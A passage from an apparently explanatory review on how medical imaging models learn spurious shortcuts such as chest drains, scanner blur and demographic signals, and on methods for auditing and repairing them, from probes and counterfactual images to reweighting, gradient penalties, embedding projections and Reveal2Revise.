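- Pronounced skin grooves pushed two of the models towards benign.
- Darker surrounding skin pushed predictions towards malignant in ordinary photographs. It was the second most common difference there, and a possible reason why such models do worse on dark skin.

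How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to its importance, because frequency also depends on which differences the generator produces easily and which ones dermatologists notice easily. Agreement with dermatologists was also an unreliable sign of a model's quality. Predictions from the app Scanoma about which image in a pair looked more malignant matched the dermatologists' judgments most often, but other models were more accurate.

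#### Probes inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers attach to one layer of a trained network to find out what information is available there. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network and trained each to detect collapsed lung. They measured confidence at each layer as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung but stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a collapsed lung, it remained higher for those with a drain. The researchers see signs of a shortcut here because networks in earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues picked up small artificial marks in late layers and image-wide noise in early ones.

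This is weak evidence, because a network may also need its late layers to recognise a collapsed lung. The probes could at most show where in the network to look for a drain signal, and they did not separate that signal from the disease.

#### Signals that people cannot see

Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR to test for signals that people can't see, such as traces of a patient's sex or race in a scan. It compares three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained on balanced data to detect the same disease, and a third trained to predict the attribute, such as sex.

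OSCAR makes a heat map for every test image, divides it into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. It takes each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network. It then measures how closely the audited network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing whatever both share with the reference network. This is a partial correlation:

r(T,A | B) = (r(T,A) − r(T,B) × r(A,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(A,B)²))

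T is the audited network, A is the attribute network, which predicts sex, and B is the reference network. If r(T,A) is 0.8, r(T,B) is 0.5 and r(A,B) is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.6 / 0.79, or about 0.76, so the audited network shares much more with the attribute network than the disease alone would explain. If r(T,A) were 0.2, the partial correlation would be zero.

To test OSCAR, the researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays chosen so that, with only 50 exceptions, the women had fluid and the men did not. The partial correlations were 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and they fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions. The important regions were spread across the chest. The researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the signal.

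A network can contain a signal without relying on it, as with the hospital information in UNI's embeddings of tissue slides. A simple classifier could tell a patient's sex about as well from the biased network's embeddings (AUC 0.924) as from the balanced network's (AUC 0.909). But the OSCAR correlations and the accuracy for the worst-served group showed that the biased network relied on this information far more.

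OSCAR has practical limits. The images must line up with one another, and the auditor needs enough balanced data to train the reference network. The auditor also has to name the attribute in advance, so OSCAR can locate an invisible signal only if somebody suspects it.

### Changing the signal

To confirm that a model uses a signal, the auditor has to change the signal and see whether the model's output changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines the spurious score to measure this. The auditor takes images that lack the signal and that the model doesn't assign to the suspect class, then adds the signal to them. The score is the fraction that the model now puts in that class. If adding a drain to 500 X-rays that a model classifies as normal makes it report a collapsed lung in 300, the score is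 0.6. In their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on the signal if its score was above 0.85 and as free of it if the score was below 0.1.

Some signals, such as colour, are easy to change in an image. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images by computer and ran all five models on them again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma prediction by up to 0.17 on its output scale and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' findings had suggested. Camera settings or room lighting could therefore change a model's prediction. The researchers could not confirm most of the other signals this way because no reliable tool could add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

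Image generators may fill this gap. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a short written instruction. Researchers can use it to test whether a model uses one disease as a shortcut for another, which could happen because very sick patients often have several. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. RoentMod added the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases for six conditions. It was less reliable for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped these two.

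They then added one condition at a time to X-rays with no reported disease and recorded how the predictions of four existing models changed. In all four, predictions also changed for conditions that had not been added. In Ark+, which was affected least, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. In ElixrB, the predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles.

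These shifts probably overstate the models' faults. The reviewers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images in which RoentMod had been prompted to add something else, and in 92% of those with added lung fluid. A model that reported an enlarged heart where the reviewers saw one was right. Some conditions also occur together for medical reasons, as pneumonia and lung cancer do. The generator may also leave traces that people can't see but a network can detect. An auditor could check for such traces by running images through the generator without specifying a disease, since a reliable edit should then leave the predictions unchanged.

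Cooke and colleagues tested only what happens when a disease appears, so a model whose output doesn't change when a disease disappears would pass. To test for the drain shortcut, an auditor would want to add a drain to an image of a healthy chest and erase one from an image of a chest with a collapsed lung. If erasing the drain makes the model miss the collapse, the model depends on the drain even when the disease is visible.

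### When nobody suspects the signal

In most published heat maps of shortcuts, the researchers already knew or suspected what they were looking for. These examples can still give the impression that explanations will expose whatever is wrong with a model. Adebayo and colleagues tested how explanations perform when the auditor doesn't know or suspect what to look for.

The researchers planted signals in three sets of training images: hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each always appeared with one class. The researchers used the spurious score to select models that relied on a signal and normal models that didn't. They then compared three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept activation vectors, and lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

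They compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and two random images score close to 0. The table gives the results for four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| What the researchers compared | Similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The reliant model's map of a tagged image, and a perfect map of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | The maps find the tag if the auditor picks an image that has it |
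| Both models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35–0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth | How little an untagged image would alert the auditor |
| The normal model's map of a tagged image, and a perfect map of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | The maps often highlight the tag even when the model ignores it |

The last row shows a risk of false alarms. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag still has to change the tag and check whether the prediction changes. Otherwise, a developer may spend months correcting a fault that doesn't exist. The second row is less clear. The two models' maps did differ on untagged images, since a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak on the researchers' own scale. But an auditor usually has just one model and no second map to compare, and a different-looking map of an untagged hand wouldn't indicate that the problem is a tag.

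Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and rarely raised false alarms. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the reliant models from the normal ones. Neither heat maps nor concept activation vectors reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. The lists of influential training images included more images with the signal, even the blur, when a model relied on it. But an auditor would already have to know the signal to choose a suitable test image and recognise the pattern.

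They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
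|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median answer from 4 to 3, which is neutral. They seem to have raised some doubt, but the model would probably still have gone into use. Doctors auditing a model in their own field might notice more, since they know what a hand X-ray should look like.

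*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to these results from the same year, argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to score all types of explanation on the same scale. Both positions can be right, because an explanation can contain a clue that people miss, like the highlighted bones in Jabbour's heat maps.

Later methods have made auditors more likely to detect signals in some cases. The dermatologists in the 2023 audit noticed the pink tint without a list of planted signals to look for, and the colour experiment confirmed it. They probably succeeded because counterfactual images show what changes as well as where, and because they looked at thousands of pairs instead of a few maps. OSCAR can detect signals that no person could see, but only for attributes that the auditor names.

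Nobody knows how many signals the dermatologists missed, because there was no full list of the signals the model used. A developer could test auditors on a known signal by training a copy of a model on images with a secret mark in one class, then giving them this copy and a clean one without saying which is which. If they can't find the mark, it is little reassurance that they found nothing in the real model.

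## Deciding whether a cue is medical knowledge or a spurious signal

An audit can establish that a model relies on a cue, but not whether it should. To decide that, a panel of experts can ask five questions about each cue:

1. Is there a plausible biological mechanism? The panel should be able to explain how the disease, or something that causes it, would produce the cue.
2. Does the cue come before the diagnosis, or does it follow from care the patient has already had? A chest drain or ink around a mole means that a doctor already suspected something.
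3. Does it hold at other hospitals and on other equipment? *SHORTKIT-ML* cites hip fracture data in which the identity of the scanner predicted the label perfectly, a pattern that other hospitals are unlikely to share.
4. Does it add information after adjustment for known factors? A cue that only reveals the patient's age tells doctors nothing they can't read in the record.
5. Would the model still be useful where the cue is absent? The model is most likely to miss sick patients who lack it.

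### Skin around a lesion

Two research groups found that networks use the skin around a lesion, but they drew different conclusions. Tschandl and colleagues taught students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, a sign of actinic keratosis. They argue that a network's attention to the background can be part of a valid concept and is not necessarily a Clever Hans effect. DeGrave and colleagues, who audited models that detect melanoma, listed the texture of the background skin among potentially undesirable features.

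| Question | Sun damage as a sign of actinic keratosis | Brown spots and skin grooves as signs for or against melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Strong: ultraviolet light damages the skin and causes the lesion | Uncertain: spots may reflect age or sun exposure, and grooves may also reflect the part of the body |
| Timing | The damage comes before the lesion | Both usually come before the lesion |
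| Other hospitals | Uncertain: damaged skin may partly identify the clinic | Doubtful: spots push some models towards melanoma and others towards benign |
| Added information | Uncertain: older patients have more sun damage | Uncertain: both may only repeat the patient's age or the lesion's location |
| Cue absent | Partly useful: Bowen's disease caused by a papillomavirus usually lacks the sign | Risky: a lack of grooves helped lead one app to call a harmless lesion melanoma |

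Of the 1,511 images in Tschandl's test collection, 928 came from a Vienna hospital and 267 from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, whose patients typically have chronic sun damage. If the training images had a similar mix, and Queensland supplied more than its share of the actinic keratoses, damaged skin would partly indicate which clinic took the photograph. Researchers could check this by comparing actinic keratoses with other lesions from the same clinic, in patients of similar age and on the same part of the body.

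The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different diseases. Sun damage makes actinic keratosis more likely than a harmless mole, for reasons dermatologists understand. It may not help distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes, some of which are also common on older, sun-damaged skin. So a panel has to judge a cue in relation to a particular diagnosis.

### Chest drains and blurred slides

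A chest drain passes three of the five questions. It has a clear medical link to collapsed lung, would predict the condition at almost any hospital, and adds statistical information to the other findings. But it fails on timing, because doctors insert it after the diagnosis, and it doesn't help with untreated patients, whose collapsed lungs the audited models missed more often. Either failure is enough to reject the cue for a tool meant to find new cases. A researcher who only wants to find treated cases in an archive could accept it.

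In the colon cancer project, the survival model gave out-of-focus patches a low risk. Blur comes from the scanner, after the surgeon has removed the tumour, so it has no biological link to survival. But those patches also contained mostly low-grade tumour, and grade is linked to survival. A laboratory could test which cue the model was using by scanning the same slides again in focus. If the predicted risk changes, the model was responding to the blur; if it stays the same, the tumour's grade is a likelier explanation, and pathologists already record that.

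### How much images reveal about a patient's race, age and sex

Age, sex and race need separate consideration because each can reflect both real differences in risk and unequal care. They are also hard to keep out of a model. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they can't see in an image. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even on images from hospitals not represented in their training data.

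The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to recognise race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Networks still recognised race after Gichoya and colleagues filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one-ninth of the image was enough to identify race. The researchers concluded that it could be impossible to make a model "colourblind" by removing the features that reveal race.

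Later work suggests that some of the signal comes from how staff take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, were major contributors. Heart ultrasound videos may contain no separate signal for race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but not race. Their predictions of race seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

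A network that can learn to recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. When Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease and then tried to read race from its embeddings, the AUC was only 0.64. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports higher AUCs for race in three current general-purpose networks, from 0.68 to 0.78, and AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 for sex.

Researchers can test whether a model uses such information by varying how much of it the embeddings contain and checking whether the performance differences between groups also change. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this method because both biology and shortcuts can contribute to a difference between groups, so finding a difference does not establish either cause.

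### Judging age, sex and race separately

Age affects the risk of many diseases, so it passes the questions on mechanism and timing. But doctors already know the patient's age and may count it twice. Suppose 5% of all patients have pneumonia, but 20% of those over 80 do. An 85-year-old's X-ray shows no evidence for or against pneumonia, and the model gives a probability of 20% only because the bones look old. If the doctor has already put the risk at 20% because of the patient's age, and mistakes the model's rise from 5% to 20% for evidence from the lungs, they will raise their estimate to 54%.

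Sex directly affects the risk of some diseases, such as breast cancer. In such cases, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a model's reliance on a characteristic should match that characteristic's causal effect. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* makes a similar case for using age and sex to interpret ECGs. Of the methods it compares for making models fairer, the one that removed demographic information was the least accurate. But a model that uses sex can also reproduce unequal care, for example when it learns from the labels of doctors who underdiagnosed heart failure in women.

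Race is the hardest of the three to justify as a diagnostic cue. Gichoya and colleagues treat it as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Yang and colleagues add that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through socioeconomic status, and that such effects can change with place and time. A link between race and disease at one hospital may therefore not hold at another. The panel should ask what race stands for in the data and whether the hospital can measure that factor directly.

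### What happened at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and several methods for reducing demographic shortcuts. They compared how often the networks missed disease in different groups and found a gap of up to 30% between the youngest and oldest adults. Networks whose embeddings contained more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five comparisons they highlight.

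In Boston, the best methods closed much of the gap with little loss of AUC. But when networks predicted that an X-ray showed no disease, those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the true rates better for some groups than for others.

The improvement often failed to carry over to X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a disease and a demographic characteristic. In five, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In another test, a network trained in California was equally likely to mistakenly clear sick men and sick women. In Boston, that error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men.

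Removing demographic information still helped somewhat. Across 42 comparisons, networks chosen for having the least demographic information in their embeddings had smaller gaps at new hospitals than those chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. A network can probably achieve equal error rates in Boston by adapting to that hospital's mix of patients, which doesn't help elsewhere. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough.

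Larger models have not solved the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that its gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

A newer analysis attributes much of the racial difference to the cut-off score above which a model reports disease. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC. But 107 models had a significant racial difference in false alarms at one hospital, and 54 did at the other. The median gaps across all the models were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, respectively. The researchers suggest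 that hospitals check the cut-off for each group before retraining a model.

These results don't rule out a racial shortcut. If a model added the same amount to the score of every patient in one group, the patients in that group would stay in the same order, so the group's AUC wouldn't change. The group would have more false alarms, which is what Lotfinia and colleagues found. They note that their tests don't identify the cause, and that the lack of a significant difference in AUC doesn't prove that the groups are equal. But 64 of the 117 models did have significant differences in AUC between age groups within hospitals, which changing the cut-off can't correct.

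### Rejecting true signs and explaining false ones

Experts can reject a true finding because it is unfamiliar. Tschandl and colleagues suspect that "visual entrenchment" keeps doctors' attention on the lesion, and a panel of experts with the same habit might dismiss any cue in the background. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature that established several of the background features as common diagnostic signs, which is a reason for caution. But a real discovery would also be missing from the literature, so a cue is worth testing in new patients if unfamiliarity is the only objection to it.

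The opposite mistake is to invent a mechanism for a false cue, which is easy to do. If brown spots raise a model's melanoma score, a panel can point to sun exposure, and if they lower it, the panel can say that older people have many harmless spots. Since the panel could explain either result, a plausible explanation is not much evidence that the cue is medically valid.

A panel could measure how often it finds mechanisms for invalid cues by reviewing real cues mixed with decoys, such as cues whose direction somebody has secretly reversed. Suppose it reviews 100 cues, of which 20 are valid, and finds a mechanism for 18 of those and for 56 of the other 80. If it accepts every cue for which it finds a mechanism, only 24% of the accepted cues are valid. The panel would do better to write down the direction it expects for each cue before seeing the model's result.

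### Explanations that a test can prove wrong

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose treating an explanation as a hypothesis, stated in ordinary language, that predicts the model's output on new images. By this definition, a heat map is only a measurement. A good explanation must also be open to criticism, hard to change without spoiling its predictions, and independent of the authority of whoever proposed it. The brown-spot story fails the requirement of being hard to change because it fits either result.

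Schirris and colleagues tried this on an open-source network that estimates risk from slides of colorectal cancer. They wanted to test what its developers' analyses had suggested about which tissues should raise or lower the score. They found places on a slide where one kind of tissue meets another, then moved the network's square field of view in small steps so that the new tissue gradually entered it.

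| Tissue entering the field of view | Predicted effect on risk score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fat cells mingled with tumour cells | Rises | Rose, with highly consistent results |
| Normal glands | Falls | Rose, and glands often scored very high elsewhere |
| Immune cells (lymphocytes) | Falls | Rose in the example shown, though many other areas with these cells scored low |

The claim about fat held up, but the other two need revising. The evidence is still informal because the researchers describe examples instead of counting results. Each step also removes some tissue from the opposite side of the square.

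They also tried to score whole explanations automatically. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described 132 patches and used an explanation to predict whether the network had rated each one high or low risk. The detailed explanation gave an AUC of 0.62, and so did a crude one in which tumour cells raise the risk and lymphocytes lower it. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method can help to expose a useless explanation, but it did not separate two reasonable ones. The crude explanation matched the detailed one despite its doubtful claim about lymphocytes, so an explanation can score relatively well and still be partly wrong.

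Even the successful test shows only that fat next to tumour cells raises this network's score. The SARIFA studies used survival data to test the separate claim that patients with that pattern die sooner. A panel should therefore write two claims for each cue, one about the model and one about patients, and state what result would refute each. For sun damage, the claim about patients could be that damaged skin is more common around actinic keratoses than around other pigmented lesions, when comparing people of the same age at the same clinic with lesions on the same part of the body. If the difference disappears in that comparison, teachers should stop presenting sun damage as a separate sign.

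## Repairing the model and checking the repair

Once experts have rejected a cue, the developers have to stop the model from relying on it. A better target label helps only if the original label was wrong, and a doctor can edit curves only in an additive model. For a neural network trained on the right label, the repair depends on what the experts can supply: labels for the images that contain the cue, marked image regions, examples that define the cue as a direction in the embedding, or a verdict on a prototype.

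### Labels for the signal

If someone has recorded which images contain the signal, the developers can change the training data so that the signal no longer predicts the disease. In the chest-drain example, they can weight each patient's contribution to the loss so that each of the four groups counts as 250 patients.

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 160 | 1.56 | 250 |
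| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 6.25 | 250 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 40 | 6.25 | 250 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 760 | 0.33 | 250 |

After weighting, drains are equally common in patients with and without the disease. A model that only detects drains is 92% accurate on the unweighted patients but 50% accurate on the weighted ones, so training no longer favors it.

Weights don't add information, however. The 80 patients in the two small groups carry half of the total weight, and the network may simply memorise their X-rays. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 patients to about 278, using the standard formula of the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Collecting more X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs is better if the hospital can find them.

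In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared rebalancing with methods that also change the network. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using X-rays chosen so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They rebalanced by repeating images from the rare groups, which has much the same effect as giving those images more weight.

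Feature disentanglement splits the embedding into two parts. The network predicts the disease from one part and the signal from the other, and the loss includes a penalty when the two parts are statistically dependent:

total loss = classification loss + λ D(z₁, z₂)

Here z₁ is the disease part, z₂ is the signal part, D measures their dependence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D can be distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent, or an estimate of mutual information, which needs an extra network.

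The table shows results on ordinary test images and on a test set with the link between sex and disease reversed. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier predicted the patient's sex from the disease part, where 50% is chance.

| Repair | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, link reversed | Sex predicted from disease part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
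| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing produced nearly all the improvement in diagnosis. Adding distance correlation removed more information about sex, but the extra 0.01 of AUC is well within the variation between training runs. Adding it helped more on retinal scans with planted image noise, where the AUC with the link reversed was 0.74 without repair, 0.90 with rebalancing alone and 0.98 with both. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for rebalancing with distance correlation.

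These methods need every training image to be labelled for the signal, and X-ray collections rarely have labels for drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes a workaround that uses a coding agent (Claude Opus 4.6), a language model that writes and runs programs. A clinician asked for a collapsed-lung model that relied less on drains. The agent proposed training a drain detector on a small labelled collection, and the clinician agreed.

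The agent used the detector's labels to balance the four groups. It also added gradient reversal, in which a second classifier learns to detect drains from the embedding while the main network learns to prevent this. On the internal test images, the partial correlation between collapsed lung and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. For patients without drains, the AUC rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on the VinDr-CXR collection and from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya.

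These are large gains at outside hospitals, but the agent combined several remedies, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The repaired model still finds only 68% of collapsed lungs in patients without drains and 55% in patients with them. Perhaps the rate is lower with drains because treated lungs have partly re-expanded, or because the repair went too far and the model now treats a drain as evidence against the disease. The agent warned in its user guide that nobody has validated the model for patients with drains. It also described a default threshold that favours specificity, even though it wrote that a missed collapse is more harmful than a false alarm. A clinician would need to settle that conflict before anyone used the model.

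### Marked image regions

An expert can also mark the part of an image that the model should ignore. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez added a penalty to the loss for relying on marked pixels:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + γ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual classification loss. For image n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. In the second term, xₙᵢ is the value of pixel i, and Aₙᵢ is 1 if the expert marked that pixel as forbidden and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the log probabilities change when the pixel changes slightly. The last term penalizes large values of the network's adjustable numbers θⱼ. The developers choose λ and γ, which set the strength of the two penalties.

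Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and a hospital tag covers only the first. The penalty is λ × 0.5², or λ × 0.25. If training lowers the first gradient to 0.1, the penalty falls to λ × 0.01. The other two pixels add nothing to the penalty, so the network can still use them.

Marking every image takes a lot of expert time. Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, spreads the work over a series of corrections. A program selects a case and shows the expert the model's prediction with an explanation. The expert corrects the diagnosis, the explanation or both, and the developers retrain the model before the next round. If the diagnosis is right but the reason is wrong, the developers can add copies of the image to the training data, varying the irrelevant part at random and keeping the label the same.

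The order of the cases could affect the expert's corrections, since someone who has just seen ten good explanations may check the eleventh less carefully. In two user studies reported at the AAAI conference in 2026, order had only a small and inconsistent effect on feedback quality, which suggests that it is not a major obstacle to this kind of repair.

#### Vision-language models as critics

A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can do some of the marking. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, asked experts only for a short written description of each class. Their method then works as follows:

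1. Select the training images on which the network is most certain, because networks tend to be confident when they use an easy shortcut.
2. Make a heat map for each image and divide the areas that raised the prediction into a few regions.
3. Give the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description to GPT-4o, which assesses whether each region is relevant.
4. Convert each assessment into a yes or no with a second prompt, and mark the irrelevant regions as forbidden.
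5. Train the network further with the loss from Ross and colleagues.

They tested this on knee X-rays to which they had added hospital tags. Half of the healthy knees in the training set had a tag, compared with 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They also used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured bandages appeared next to half of the benign lesions but only 10 of 1,800 malignant ones. The main measure was worst-group performance, the network's lowest accuracy among the four groups defined by diagnosis and the presence or absence of the tag or bandage.

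On the knee X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with GPT-4o as the critic and by 20 with the newer GPT-5. The regions that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant contained part of the tag 87% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Koebler and colleagues compared their method with three that don't use marked regions, and only theirs raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering overall accuracy. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size raised worst-group accuracy even more on the knee X-rays, but it substantially lowered overall accuracy.

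In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's choices of region. But a hospital tag is easy to recognise as irrelevant, and agreement might be lower for a signal that only a specialist would question.

### A direction in the embedding

Some signals have no region to mark. Extra brightness or a pink tint, for example, affects the whole image. Developers can instead find the signal's direction in the embedding, as with concept activation vectors, and remove it:

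h′ = h − v vᵀ(h − μ)

Here h is an image's embedding, v is the direction of the signal (scaled to length 1), and μ is the average embedding of images without the signal. The number vᵀ(h − μ) measures how far h lies from μ along v. Subtracting that multiple of v from h gives the corrected embedding h′, which the rest of the network uses to make its prediction.

Suppose h is (3, 2), v is (0.6, 0.8) and μ is (1, 1). The difference h − μ is (2, 1), and its component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The corrected embedding is (3, 2) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 0.4). This correction requires no retraining and gives every image the same position along v, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

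The result depends on how the developers find v. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods. One trains a linear classifier to separate images with the signal from images without it. The other uses the covariance between the embedding and the signal's label, which for a yes-or-no label gives the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The paper recommends the classifier for finding more images with the signal, and the difference between averages for repairing the model.

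Using the difference between averages is also risky if the signal and the disease usually occur together. In the chest-drain data, 80% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 5% of those without. If the effects of drain and disease on the embedding simply add up, the difference between the averages contains the whole effect of the drain plus three quarters of the effect of the disease, so removing it would also remove evidence of the disease. The developers can avoid this by comparing patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis.

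Another option is to train the network further with a penalty on how much its prediction changes along v. This takes more computation, but the network may learn to use better evidence in place of the signal.

### A rejected prototype

In a prototype network, an expert can reject a cue by rejecting the prototype that shows it. This repair is simple in PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023. PIP-Net scores each class by adding up prototype scores multiplied by non-negative weights, so developers can remove a prototype's effect by setting its weights to zero.

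Deleting a prototype changes the model's predictions. In the invented breast-mass example, the malignancy score was 1.65, a probability of 0.84. Without the "smooth margin" prototype, the score would be 1.79 and the probability 0.86. Even a change this small could move a borderline patient across a decision threshold.

Other prototypes may also respond to the rejected signal, and further training can create new ones that do. ProtoPDebug, a 2023 method by Bontempelli and colleagues, keeps examples of the rejected patches and, during later training, penalizes any prototype that responds to them. Experts can also name prototypes that the network should keep.

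### Reveal2Revise

Most of these repairs start with a known signal. Reveal2Revise, the framework that Pahde and colleagues extended, also searches for unknown signals. Its four steps are to find suspicious behaviour, describe the signal as a direction in the embedding, repair the model, and test it again. Developers repeat these steps until they find no new faults.

They tested the framework on four medical datasets that included both real and planted signals.

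| Dataset | Cases | Real signals | Planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC2019) | 25,331 | Bandages, rulers, skin markers, reflections | Black circle, as if from a microscope, on 20% of melanomas |
| Images of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir) | 10,662 | Insertion tubes | Timestamp on 10% of images showing disease |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 28,878 | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
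| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 21,837 | None studied | Constant noise in one lead for the first second, in 50% of tracings with thickened heart muscle |

#### Finding and labelling the signal

To find signals, the researchers grouped images by their heat maps, using SpRAy, and separately by how much each internal neuron contributed to the prediction. Skin images with rulers were scattered across the heat-map plot but formed a clear group when sorted by neuron contributions. The researchers also looked for neurons that the network used differently from the rest, which exposed the ruler again, along with a bluish tint.

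A very common signal may not look unusual. The noise in the ECGs affected half of the tracings with thickened heart muscle, so SpRAy showed these tracings as an ordinary group instead of an outlier. The researchers recognized the signal with PCX, a method that summarizes the typical ways a network reaches a given diagnosis. But PCX missed the timestamp in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on the timestamped images. It showed only medically sensible features, although adding the timestamp to every test image cut the network's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

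Once experts have confirmed that a few images contain the signal, a program uses those images to estimate the signal's direction v and ranks the other images by vᵀh, their position along v. The experts check the top-ranked images, add any new examples to the labelled set, and repeat the process. This works only if the developers choose a suitable layer of the network. In one network, the ranking for pacemakers had an AUC of 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later layer. The rankings also revealed rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

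The program can then draw a mask for each image by making a heat map of the ranking score and keeping the brightest area. The researchers measured how well these masks overlapped the true ones by dividing their shared area by their combined area. The overlap reached 0.68 for the timestamp but never exceeded 0.16 for the black circle, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge.

#### Repair results

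The table shows accuracy on the skin images for three types of network. The first number in each cell is for ordinary test images and the second is for images with the black circle added.

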